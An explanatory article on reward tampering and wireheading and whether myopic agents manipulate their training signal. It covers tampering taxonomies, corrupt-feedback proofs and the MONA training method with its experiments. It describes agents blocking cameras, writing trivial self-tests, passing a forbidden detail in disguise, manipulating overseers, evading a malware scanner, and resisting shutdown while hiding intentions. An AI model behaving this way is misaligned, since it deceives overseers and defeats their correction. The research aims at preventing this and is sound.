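# Reward tampering and wireheading: can myopic agents manipulate their own training signal?

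## Rewards, planning horizons and tampering

In reward tampering, a machine-learning agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. An agent might rewrite the program that computes its score, mislead the people who rate its work, or block the camera that a program uses to judge it. Wireheading is the most direct form, in which the agent drives the reward signal itself to a high value. Tampering is possible because rewards come from a physical process, such as a program running on a computer or a person pressing a button, and an agent that acts in the same world may be able to reach that process.

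A myopic agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and ignores later rewards. It has no incentive to carry out long schemes for later reward, which makes it seem safer than an agent that plans ahead, but some tampering may take only one action.

### The learning loop and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as a loop between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action. The environment then returns a new state and a single number, the reward. A learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each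 state.

The training signal is the number that the learning algorithm receives. In other branches of machine learning, it is usually a loss, a measure of error that training decreases rather than increases. An agent that could interfere with the process that produces its loss would raise the same problem.

Actions often have delayed effects, so the usual objective is a sum over future rewards, called the return:

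return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the present action, R₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts about 39 per cent as much as the same reward on the first. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, 10 when γ is 0.9, and 1 when γ is 0.

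The choice of discount factor, γ, changes what a system learns to do. In *GEM*, a paper on training environments for language models, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was larger or smaller. Lower values of γ made late success worth less, and the model learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the average of about 5.6 needed by the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time.

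When γ = 0, every term after R₁ vanishes. Sutton and Barto call an agent with this objective "myopic". If actions affect only the immediate reward, a myopic agent still maximises the total, because it can do so by maximising each reward separately. If actions also affect later rewards, it can end up with a much smaller total. In one of their examples, a battery-powered robot collects empty drink cans in an office. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans and risk a penalty if the battery dies, wait for somebody to bring it a can, or return to its base and recharge. Recharging earns zero reward. A myopic version of this robot would never recharge, because waiting offers some chance of a can now, while a full battery helps only in later steps.

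The word "myopic" can also describe the training. Myopic training credits an action only with its immediate reward. In REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that Liu and colleagues build on, each update strengthens an action in proportion to the return that follows it. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 reduces that return to the immediate reward. A myopic agent is a system that chooses actions for their immediate reward, and myopic training does not necessarily produce one.

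### What counts as a step

How short-sighted a myopic agent is depends on how long a step lasts. A step is one action, and it ends when a reward or a response from the environment arrives. Sutton and Barto do not tie steps to fixed intervals of time. An action can be setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor or deciding to go to graduate school.

For language models, the choice of what counts as an action is unusually open, and Liu and colleagues distinguish three conventions. The first treats each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action. An answer then consists of thousands of steps, and successful systems of this sort tend to use a single reward at the end with γ set to 1. The second treats the whole response as one action, so a model given a mathematics problem gets one reward after writing out its reasoning and answer. The third and broadest treats an entire interaction as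 one action, even if the model runs programs or searches the web several times during it.

When the action is a whole response or a whole interaction, training becomes a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a situation, acts once, and receives a reward, ending the episode. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the output as a single action, however many reasoning steps a human reader could identify in it. *RL in Name Only* (2025) extends the argument to the token-by-token formulation in the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The reward still arrives only after the complete answer, so the prompt serves as the situation and the answer as one large action.

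In a one-step problem, the discount factor has no effect because there are no later rewards. The training is myopic by definition, but the single step may contain a long plan and, under the broadest convention, many commands run on a computer. A discount factor of zero therefore restricts a language model far less than it restricts the can-collecting robot.

### Hacking, gaming and tampering

The intended reward is the reward the designers meant to give, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. In the textbook picture, the agent cannot interfere with the observed reward. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's own body, because the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a mathematical convention that nothing in a physical machine enforces. Everitt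 and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the program computing a real robot's reward always runs on a computer somewhere in the robot's environment. With enough knowledge and the right means of acting, the robot could change that program.

Reward hacking is the broadest term and covers any case where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might cover the messes with material it cannot see through.

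Everitt and Hutter distinguish between an agent exploiting a mistake in the process that computes the reward and an agent modifying that process. Exploiting a mistake is reward gaming. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) retell the standard example in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. An agent that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle one spot and repeatedly collect a stray reward instead of heading for the finishing line. This is reward gaming because the scoring rule described the task poorly and the agent did not modify the rule.

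An agent tampers with its reward when it modifies the process that determines that reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter observe in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent could in principle use this bug to redefine the score.

Tampering can strike at different parts of the process, and Everitt and Hutter divide it accordingly, using a small grid world to show how it works. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid, and its designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. The observed reward is

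(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

with the diamond setting at +1 and the rock setting at −1. The settings are themselves squares on the grid, and each flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on it. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 0. If the agent first flips the rock setting, the same arrangement pays 2, although the designers like it no better than before. This is tampering with the reward function.

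An agent can tamper with feedback when people's judgements train the reward function while the agent is at work. Everitt and Hutter add two characters to the grid, an expert who reports correctly which objects are valuable and a fool who approves of everything. The system accepts the judgement of whichever one the agent visits, so the agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool and collecting both rocks and diamonds. In a more concrete example of theirs, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot finds that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall.

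An agent can also falsify the inputs to the reward function while leaving the function and the feedback intact. It might glue a picture in front of its camera so that the reward function registers a finished task. Everitt and Hutter analyse all of these incentives with causal diagrams and propose agent designs that remove them.

The planning horizon matters in the grid world. If the agent starts several squares away from the rock setting, flipping it is a multi-step hack, in which earlier actions set up a later one. The moves towards the setting earn nothing by themselves, so a myopic agent has no reason to make them. If the agent is next to the setting and a rock already lies in the goal area, one move raises the reward by 2 at once. This is a single-step hack, and a myopic agent has at least as much reason to make the move as a far-sighted one.

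### Where "wireheading" comes from

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts that the rats would press a lever continually when the only reward was a pulse of current in a brain region called the septal area.

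*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes experiments in which a rat in a box could step on a pedal to send a current into its brain for at most half a second. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and it reached 7,000 for some electrode positions. Rats also learned a maze to get to the pedal and crossed a grid that shocked their feet. They put up with more pain for the brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal.

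These results support part of the analogy with machines. A signal that normally accompanies food or sex can reinforce behaviour on its own, and an animal will repeat the action that produces it. Foresight was not necessary for this to begin. The rats hit the pedal by accident and the current followed at once, much as in a single-step hack. (The rats that ran the maze were not myopic, since their reward came only at the end.)

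But the experimenters gave the rats access to their own reward systems by implanting the electrodes and building the pedal, so the experiments are not evidence that an agent will look for such access. Olds's results were also more mixed than the familiar story, repeated by Everitt and Hutter, that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again, while rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain slowed down considerably when they had access all day. No one knows what the rats felt, and a psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024) gives this as the reason scientists now speak of "reward centers" instead of pleasure.

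In machines, wireheading in the narrow sense means tampering that directly raises the reward signal. Africa and Ting (2026) built a very simple case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, where a language model grades its own answer and the grade becomes the reward. The model can write nonsense and give itself full marks.

Authors draw these distinctions differently. Majha and colleagues use "wireheading" to cover corrupted observations, altered reward functions and edited beliefs, so the term is about as broad as Everitt and Hutter's "tampering". Africa and Ting likewise use it for any manipulation of the measurement process. Yet they count a robot hand that learned to hover between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object, as ordinary reward hacking, even though this looks much like Everitt and Hutter's example of a picture glued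 in front of the lens. Amodei and colleagues treat reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading and do not separate gaming from tampering. A claim that an agent "wireheads" can therefore mean anything from exploiting a misleading camera angle to overwriting its reward.

There are three main views on whether a myopic agent would tamper with its training signal. The first is that it will do so whenever a single action suffices, because the tampering is then rewarded immediately. The second is that short horizons prevent the worst tampering, because gaining lasting control over the reward process takes preparation that is rewarded only later. The third is that an agent trained on reward need not want reward, because training strengthens some behaviours at the expense of others, and the resulting system may pursue something else entirely. People disagree partly about how much one action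 can accomplish when it may be a whole answer or a long session at a computer, and partly about whether training that gives credit one step at a time can still reinforce preparatory moves. They also disagree about whether the agent's objective is the physical signal or what the signal measures, and about what language models actually do when they can change their own grade.

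## The case that short-sighted agents still tamper

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) says that myopic agents have an incentive to tamper with the physical implementation of their reward functions. Its example is an agent that maximises an overseer's approval and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. A drug that made the overseer delighted with whatever the agent had just done would raise the agent's score at once, so the agent would gain from administering it even if it had no interest in the future.

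Approval is feedback in which an overseer scores an action by how good they expect its consequences to be. A myopic agent can then benefit from the overseer's foresight by picking the action with the highest score. The can-collecting robot that never recharged would do so if an overseer, knowing that a full battery would be useful later, gave recharging a high score straight away. But the score still has to get from the overseer to the learning algorithm, and the agent may be able to interfere on the way.

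### Feedback as part of the world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), a paper on a simulated environment for studying tampering, questions the textbook convention that an agent cannot alter its own reward. Its examples involve people and institutions as well as computer programs.

In one example, an automated assistant learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. It could raise those ratings by steering the user towards addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. In another, an AI manages a country's economy and earns reward for good economic indicators. It might find ways to influence the surveys to lower reported unemployment without lowering real unemployment. In a third, an AI runs a trading firm and subtly changes the function that computes the firm's profit. The owners could expose the error by selling everything for cash, but doing that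 regularly would be expensive, so they might lose a lot of money before they noticed.

Human overseers are especially hard to isolate from an agent's influence. An overseer cannot approve an action without learning something about it, and Xu and Hubinger point out that any information a person receives alters their mental state. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a follow-up post from the same year, gives the example of an agent persuading its overseer that it is conscious and deserves reward. A system that communicates in text might do this in one message. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar incentive in language models trained on ratings from users, some of whom are vulnerable to manipulation.

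How much software shifts people's judgement is less clear. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which recommendation algorithms significantly changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. They also note that most large experiments on recommendation algorithms and political polarisation have found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

In many existing systems, the agent cannot reach the feedback. Simulated games usually keep the reward outside the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically apart from the computers that calculate its rewards. Kumar and colleagues expect this separation to become less common in important applications, particularly where people have to provide the feedback.

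### A model of corrupted feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turns the informal argument into a proof. It uses an extension of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of how states, actions and rewards follow one another. The extension, called a corrupt feedback MDP, adds a set of queries the agent can put to its overseer, a set of possible answers, and a corruption function that determines what the agent receives in place of the overseer's answer.

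A single step then runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action and submits a query.
2. The overseer answers the query with some feedback. When the feedback is approval, the query names an action a, and the answer is a number, δ(s, a).
3. The agent's action moves the world into a new state, s′.
4. The agent receives the answer after the corruption function has acted on it. What that function does can depend on s′.

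A short-sighted agent can tamper because its action changes the world before the agent receives its score. In ordinary training, the overseer scores the same action that the agent takes, so an action can corrupt its own score.

If corruption could take any form, learning might be impossible. A corruption function that replaced every score with the same constant, for example, would leave nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore study a simple kind, additive corruption, in which each state adds a fixed amount to whatever score the overseer gave:

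score received = δ(s, a) + c(s′)

Here c(s′) is the corruption in the new state. A myopic agent picks the action with the highest expected score on the present step, which is the action a that maximises

δ(s, a) + expected value of c(s′) after taking a in s

The designers wanted the agent to choose the action that maximises δ(s, a) alone. The agent's choice can differ from that action only if some actions lead to more corruption than others. If a faulty meter added 10 to every action's score, the agent would still rank its actions exactly as the overseer does and would carry on working.

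### When tampering wins

Let a* be the action that the overseer most approves of in state s. Let a′ be another action, one that is more likely to lead to a particular state z. Suppose the corruption is L in state z and zero everywhere else, and let D be the difference between the two actions' probabilities of reaching z. The myopic agent's expected gain from choosing a′ over a* is

D × L − [δ(s, a*) − δ(s, a′)]

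The first term is the extra corruption that the agent can expect, and the bracket is the approval it gives up. The gain is positive, and the agent tampers, when

L > [δ(s, a*) − δ(s, a′)] ÷ D

The discount factor does not appear in this condition, because the agent pays the cost and collects the benefit on the same step.

This is an existence proof. As long as some alternative to the best action leads to a different distribution of next states, a large enough corruption in the right place will make the alternative score higher. Myopia alone therefore cannot guarantee honest behaviour. The proof does not show how large the corruption would be in any real system, or whether such a system would contain a state like z.

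Uesato and colleagues think additive corruption is too simple for many real settings, since some actions might inflate only the scores for queries about those same actions. This seriously limits the remedy they propose, but it does not undermine the negative result, which needs only one kind of corruption under which tampering increases reward.

Another objection is that many real scores have a maximum, so no button could add an arbitrarily large number. Africa and Ting prove a version of the result for rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields 1, while honest actions yield at most r on average, with r below 1. For any discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, tampering at every step gives the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that starts with an honest action gets at most r now and the best possible return afterwards, for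 a total of at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − r, so even an agent that averages 0.95 by acting honestly would get more by tampering.

The result depends on tampering always working. If tampering gave a reward of 1 only nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, a myopic agent averaging 0.95 from honest work would have no reason to switch. The result also depends on the agent being able to tamper everywhere, which removes any difference between short-sighted and far-sighted agents. The two differ again when the agent must first do something to get access.

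### A button at hand and a button next door

Suppose a myopic agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to its score with probability 0.9. The overseer correctly gives working an approval of 1 and pressing an approval of 0. The expected score is 1 for working and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for pressing, so the agent presses the button. It would press for any addition above about 1.11, which is the approval gap (1) divided by the difference in the probability of tampering (0.9).

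Uesato and colleagues ran a version of this example in which the tampering action always adds 10. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When each score was for the action the agent had just taken, the algorithm settled on tampering immediately, even though they had set its initial estimates to favour the honest action.

If the button is instead in the next room, the agent at the desk can either work, for an approval of 1, or walk to the button, for an approval of 0.2. It can press the button only on the following step. The table compares a myopic agent with one that has a discount factor of 0.9 and two steps to act.

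| Situation | Keep working | Go for the button |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic agent, button at hand | 1 | 9 |
| Myopic agent, button next door | 1 | 0.2 |
| Discount factor 0.9, button next door | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 |

The myopic agent keeps working, while the far-sighted agent walks to the button. It takes only a little foresight to prefer walking, since 0.2 + 9γ exceeds 1 + γ for any discount factor γ above 0.1. If the button added 1,000 instead of 10, a discount factor of 0.001 would be enough. A nearly myopic agent may therefore behave like a far-sighted one when the reward for tampering is large.

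The view thus predicts that myopic agents take opportunities to tamper but do not create them, and Uesato and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated three-dimensional world. However, the agent's legitimate work can bring it to the button. If the overseer wants a file from the next room and gives walking there an approval of 1.5, the myopic agent will go there for that approval. Once it arrives, it can reach the button and presses it. Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopia may be enough to prevent tampering when every opportunity to tamper lies far from the path the best honest agent would follow, and that whether this is the case varies from task to task.

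Whether a short-sighted agent tampers also depends on what counts as one action. If the agent can issue the instruction "go next door and press the button" as a single action, the distance to the button no longer prevents tampering. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* takes this to its extreme, claiming that agents that choose actions for their consequences would take over the world if they could do it fast enough, however short their horizons.

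### Finding out that tampering pays

The calculations so far are for an agent that can tamper and whose behaviour already reflects the reward from tampering. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to tamper at least once before training can reinforce it.

In the button example, suppose the agent presses with probability p, and REINFORCE adjusts a single number that sets p through a logistic curve. Pressing earns 8 more than working on average, and the average push towards pressing is proportional to 8 × p × (1 − p). If the agent presses half the time, that product is 2. If it presses once in a thousand steps, the product is about 0.008, and if it never presses, it is zero. Training therefore reinforces rare tampering slowly, although on average each update makes it a little more likely. Kumar and colleagues saw this problem in simulations that stored the agent's score in the positions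 of movable blocks. When the blocks were too far from the objects the agent was supposed to collect, it did not explore enough to learn that it could tamper.

Tampering is harder to discover through some channels than others. In a carefully designed system, it may be that only a rare and specific sequence of actions can affect the program that computes the reward, and random exploration is unlikely to find it. A human overseer is much easier to influence by accident. Kumar and colleagues observe that an assistant will naturally recommend some political content, some of it polarising. If those recommendations happen to make the user easier to please, the assistant has discovered a way of tampering in the course of its ordinary work. Designers can therefore reasonably rely on the difficulty of discovery to protect an isolated computer, but it is a poor defence for a person the agent has to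 talk to.

A more capable agent that understood how the button affected its score might be able to predict the result of pressing it without first pressing it by accident. It would act on that prediction only if it were pursuing a high score, and whether training on reward produces such agents is a separate dispute.

### Disapproval and smaller steps

Xu and Hubinger themselves raise the obvious reply that overseers disapprove of tampering, so an agent that maximises approval should not tamper. In the button example, the overseer could score pressing at −20 instead of 0. The expected score for pressing would then fall to −20 + 9 = −11, and the agent would work instead.

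Disapproval of this kind raises the threshold at which tampering is worthwhile, but it doesn't limit how much tampering can add to the score. The approval gap is now 21, so the button has to add more than about 23.3 to be worth pressing. Pressing a button that added 100 would still be the best action, with an expected score of 70. The overseer also has to recognise tampering to mark it down, and may miss subtle forms.

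It also matters when the overseer scores the action. An overseer who has already been drugged may approve of the drugging and not give it a low score, whereas one who judges the proposal beforehand can still disapprove. Xu and Hubinger, like Uesato and colleagues, therefore try to solve the problem by separating the judgement from the action, a technique known as decoupling.

Supporters of myopic training accept much of this argument. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a co-author of MONA, a method that trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner concedes that an agent may still have an incentive to win high approval by bad means within one step. He argues that one step offers fewer ways to trick an overseer than ten. Over many steps, an agent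 can also move into situations that people do not understand, where they may trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement. With single steps, the overseer starts from a situation they understand and can penalise moves away from it. Lindner does not dispute the arithmetic of the button, but he challenges the assumption that a single step will often put a large, unnoticed corruption within the agent's reach.

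## The case that short horizons remove the worst tampering

The second view is that the most dangerous tampering requires steps that earn reward only later, so a myopic agent has no reason to take them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the most developed version of this argument in *MONA*, which presents a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They want the method to leave designers with only single-step hacks, which they expect to be easier to find and fix.

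### Why multi-step hacks may be worse

Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy with a high return that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. An agent that blocks a camera and then cheats out of its sight meets this definition, but a chatbot that flatters its user to get a good rating does not, because it needs only one reply.

Longer plans are harder to check, partly because there are so many of them. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has ten possible one-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. An early step can also undermine the evaluation of later ones. For example, if the agent blocks a camera, nobody can see what it does next.

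AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol is an example of the unfamiliar situations that worry Lindner. The program played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward may be faulty, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

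When developers notice a hack, they usually patch it by changing the reward to discourage the bad behaviour. This fails if nobody notices the hack, and it can also backfire. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money and starts sending ransomware. If the developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner detects malicious code, ordinary training might teach it to compress the code to evade the scanner.

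### Tampering and shutdown

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a far-sighted agent that tampers has a further reason to cause trouble. A capable agent that pursues reward and understands how its training works could work out that each of its past successes ended with a high number in a particular part of a computer's memory. If it could write that number itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step from then on, whether or not it did anything useful.

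People who noticed the tampering would probably switch the agent off, which would end its rewards. The agent would therefore have reason to prevent a shutdown and to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts. It would also have reason to hide its intentions until it was powerful enough to succeed.

The discount factor determines how much an agent loses if it is shut down after tampering. If tampering yields a reward of 1 at every step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the whole stream at 100 and would lose 99 if it were shut down after the first step. A myopic agent, with a discount factor of zero, would lose nothing, so it might overwrite its reward and then do nothing to stop an engineer from unplugging it.

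Bengio and colleagues call their takeover scenario speculative, and it requires an agent that aims at reward and has the means to seize control. But if such agents are possible, a short horizon removes the link between tampering and resistance to shutdown. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among the ways to make an agent less able to form complex and dangerous plans.

### Replacing outcomes with forecasts

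In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises the return, which consists of the immediate reward and a bracket of later ones:

r(s, a) + expected value of [γ r(s′, a′) + γ² r(s″, a″) + …]

The bracketed term gives the agent its foresight. If a strange first move leads to a high reward ten steps later, training makes that move more likely, even if nobody knows why it worked.

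MONA removes the bracket and puts an overseer's judgement in its place. The agent learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Suppose an agent has to design a program and then write it. Ordinary training rewards the design step based on the finished program's score. Under MONA, the overseer reads the design and scores how promising it looks, and the program's score is used to train only the writing step.

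This works even if the overseer does not recognise a hack, as long as they rate the preparatory step no higher than an honest alternative. In the interview with Filan, Lindner argues that such steps will usually look odd for the task at hand, and an overseer who cannot see the point of an action has little reason to rate it highly.

Giving feedback on every step does not by itself make training myopic. Some existing methods score each step of a model's reasoning but add up the scores over the whole episode. An early action still gets credit for whatever it makes possible later, so training favours a process that looks good and also sets up a high final score. Farquhar and colleagues apply MONA to a neural network by cutting each recorded episode into separate one-step episodes, adding the approval to each reward, and then running the usual training algorithm.

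### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get a higher total reward by controlling that variable directly. Such an incentive is possible in the graph exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to a reward the agent is maximising.

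Their Theorem 3.1 compares the two kinds of agent as each takes action aᵢ in an episode that ends at step T. In the diagram, sᵢ is the state that this action directly affects.

| Agent | Control incentives when taking action aᵢ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | All states from sᵢ to the end, and all rewards from rᵢ to the end |
| MONA | Only sᵢ, the instantaneous reward rᵢᴵ and the approval rᵢᴬ |

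The proof traces paths along the arrows in the causal diagram. For the ordinary agent, a path runs from the action aᵢ through sᵢ and each later state to each later reward, and all of those rewards count towards its objective. The MONA agent's objective includes only the present step's reward and approval, and no path from aᵢ reaches either of them through a later state.

The theorem is compatible with the earlier proof that myopic agents can gain by tampering. Pressing a button within reach corrupts the score through the state that the action directly produces, and the MONA agent still has an incentive to control that state. It has no incentive to prepare the states in which it will collect later scores. The theorem depends on the diagram being accurate, and it concerns what the training objective rewards, which may differ from what a trained system pursues.

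### An agent that writes its own tests

The experiment closest to a language model setting its own reward is called test-driven development. Farquhar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, short programming problems in plain English. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. It then saw the problem and its own tests and wrote the program.

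A second, unchanging copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but had no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. To measure whether the programs worked, the experimenters used ten to twenty reliable tests for each problem, which they kept out of training.

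Both training methods used the same scores and gave the test-writing score a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Only ordinary training also counted the program's score when training the first step, writing the tests. As an invented example, suppose thorough tests score 1 and the resulting program passes 70 per cent of them, while trivial tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all. Without penalties and discounting, the first step's reward under ordinary training is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones. Under MONA, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.09, so training favours thorough tests.

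The real runs followed this pattern across ten random seeds per method. Ordinary training reached a higher observed reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the held-out tests, and MONA's were much better. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function.

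The two models began to differ before any hacking appeared in the training curves. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences.

The set-up was somewhat artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement during training. They think this subtly affected what the model explored.

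Filan's more basic doubt in the interview was that a grader that checked only correctness would score a trivial test as highly as a thorough one, since both can be correct. Lindner replied that the grader also tended to favour fuller tests, although nobody had asked it to, and that this was probably the main reason MONA avoided trivial ones. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone, but Lindner would expect the model to keep its initial habits in that case, since training would not push it towards either kind of test.

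In the invented example, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer honest preparation if the trivial tests scored 1 instead of 0.9. The method therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers honest preparation. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person reading ten copies of one test would find them strange even without spotting the hack. This requirement is much weaker than detecting the hack, but a sufficiently persuasive system might still defeat it by making bad preparation look good.

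### An agent that blocks the camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment models tampering with a sensor. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole, and its designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

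The observed reward is 1 for each box in the hole. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. The agent also loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Without the step penalty, pushing in one box gives an observed and intended reward of 1, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes gives an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by computing the best strategy for the intended reward and using that strategy's expected future reward as the approval. They added random noise to imitate overseers with poorer foresight. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one step (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary reinforcement learning).

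With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone, while agents with long horizons learned to block it. Noisier approval made short-sighted agents fail more often, so good performance required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could look further ahead before it began to hack. A designer usually doesn't know how complex the easiest hack is, so the horizon would have to be a cautious guess.

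Removing the approval altogether showed that, in this environment, the short horizon made the agent safe and the approval helped it solve the task. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval did.

The same contrast appeared when a neural network replaced the exact calculation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath re-ran the exact version of the experiment, but the neural-network figures are a check of existing results, not an independent replication.

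Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always hacked, to test whether a short horizon had helped only by keeping the agent from discovering the camera trick. MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

In these results, the overseer's approval was computed from the right answer. Given such good forecasts, agents trained with one-step horizons followed them and did not pursue the extra reward available from a blocked camera. The results do not show whether people could supply forecasts this good for a hard task.

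In another two-step experiment, a language model assessing loan applications learned to pass itself a forbidden detail in disguise under ordinary training but not under MONA. A further experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They sometimes tried this, but under ordinary training they settled on the same honest bidding as under MONA, so there was no multi-step hack to prevent.

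### When approval depends on outcomes

Designers could improve the overseer's forecasts by letting events play out before giving approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. After the agent's first step, a frozen model (one no longer being trained) completed the task, and its result became the approval for that step. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its later self, but it learned to steer the frozen model instead, and the hack returned.

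If approval depends on what happens later, the causal diagram contains a path from the action through later states to the number the agent is maximising. This restores the agent's incentive to control those states, even though the training horizon is still one step.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help.
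2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on with the task.
3. The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each action.

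They expect that predicting the action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they used it in their main experiments. A prediction market is riskier because traders might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid accordingly without disclosing it. An overseer who finishes the task themselves could complete a hack unknowingly if the agent's first step nudged them towards it. Passing back the final real-world reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

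Heath began to explore this range by replacing the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action was intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

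This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers had also learned from examples of hacking, so the experiment did not test an overseer who cannot recognise hacking.

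### What MONA leaves unsolved

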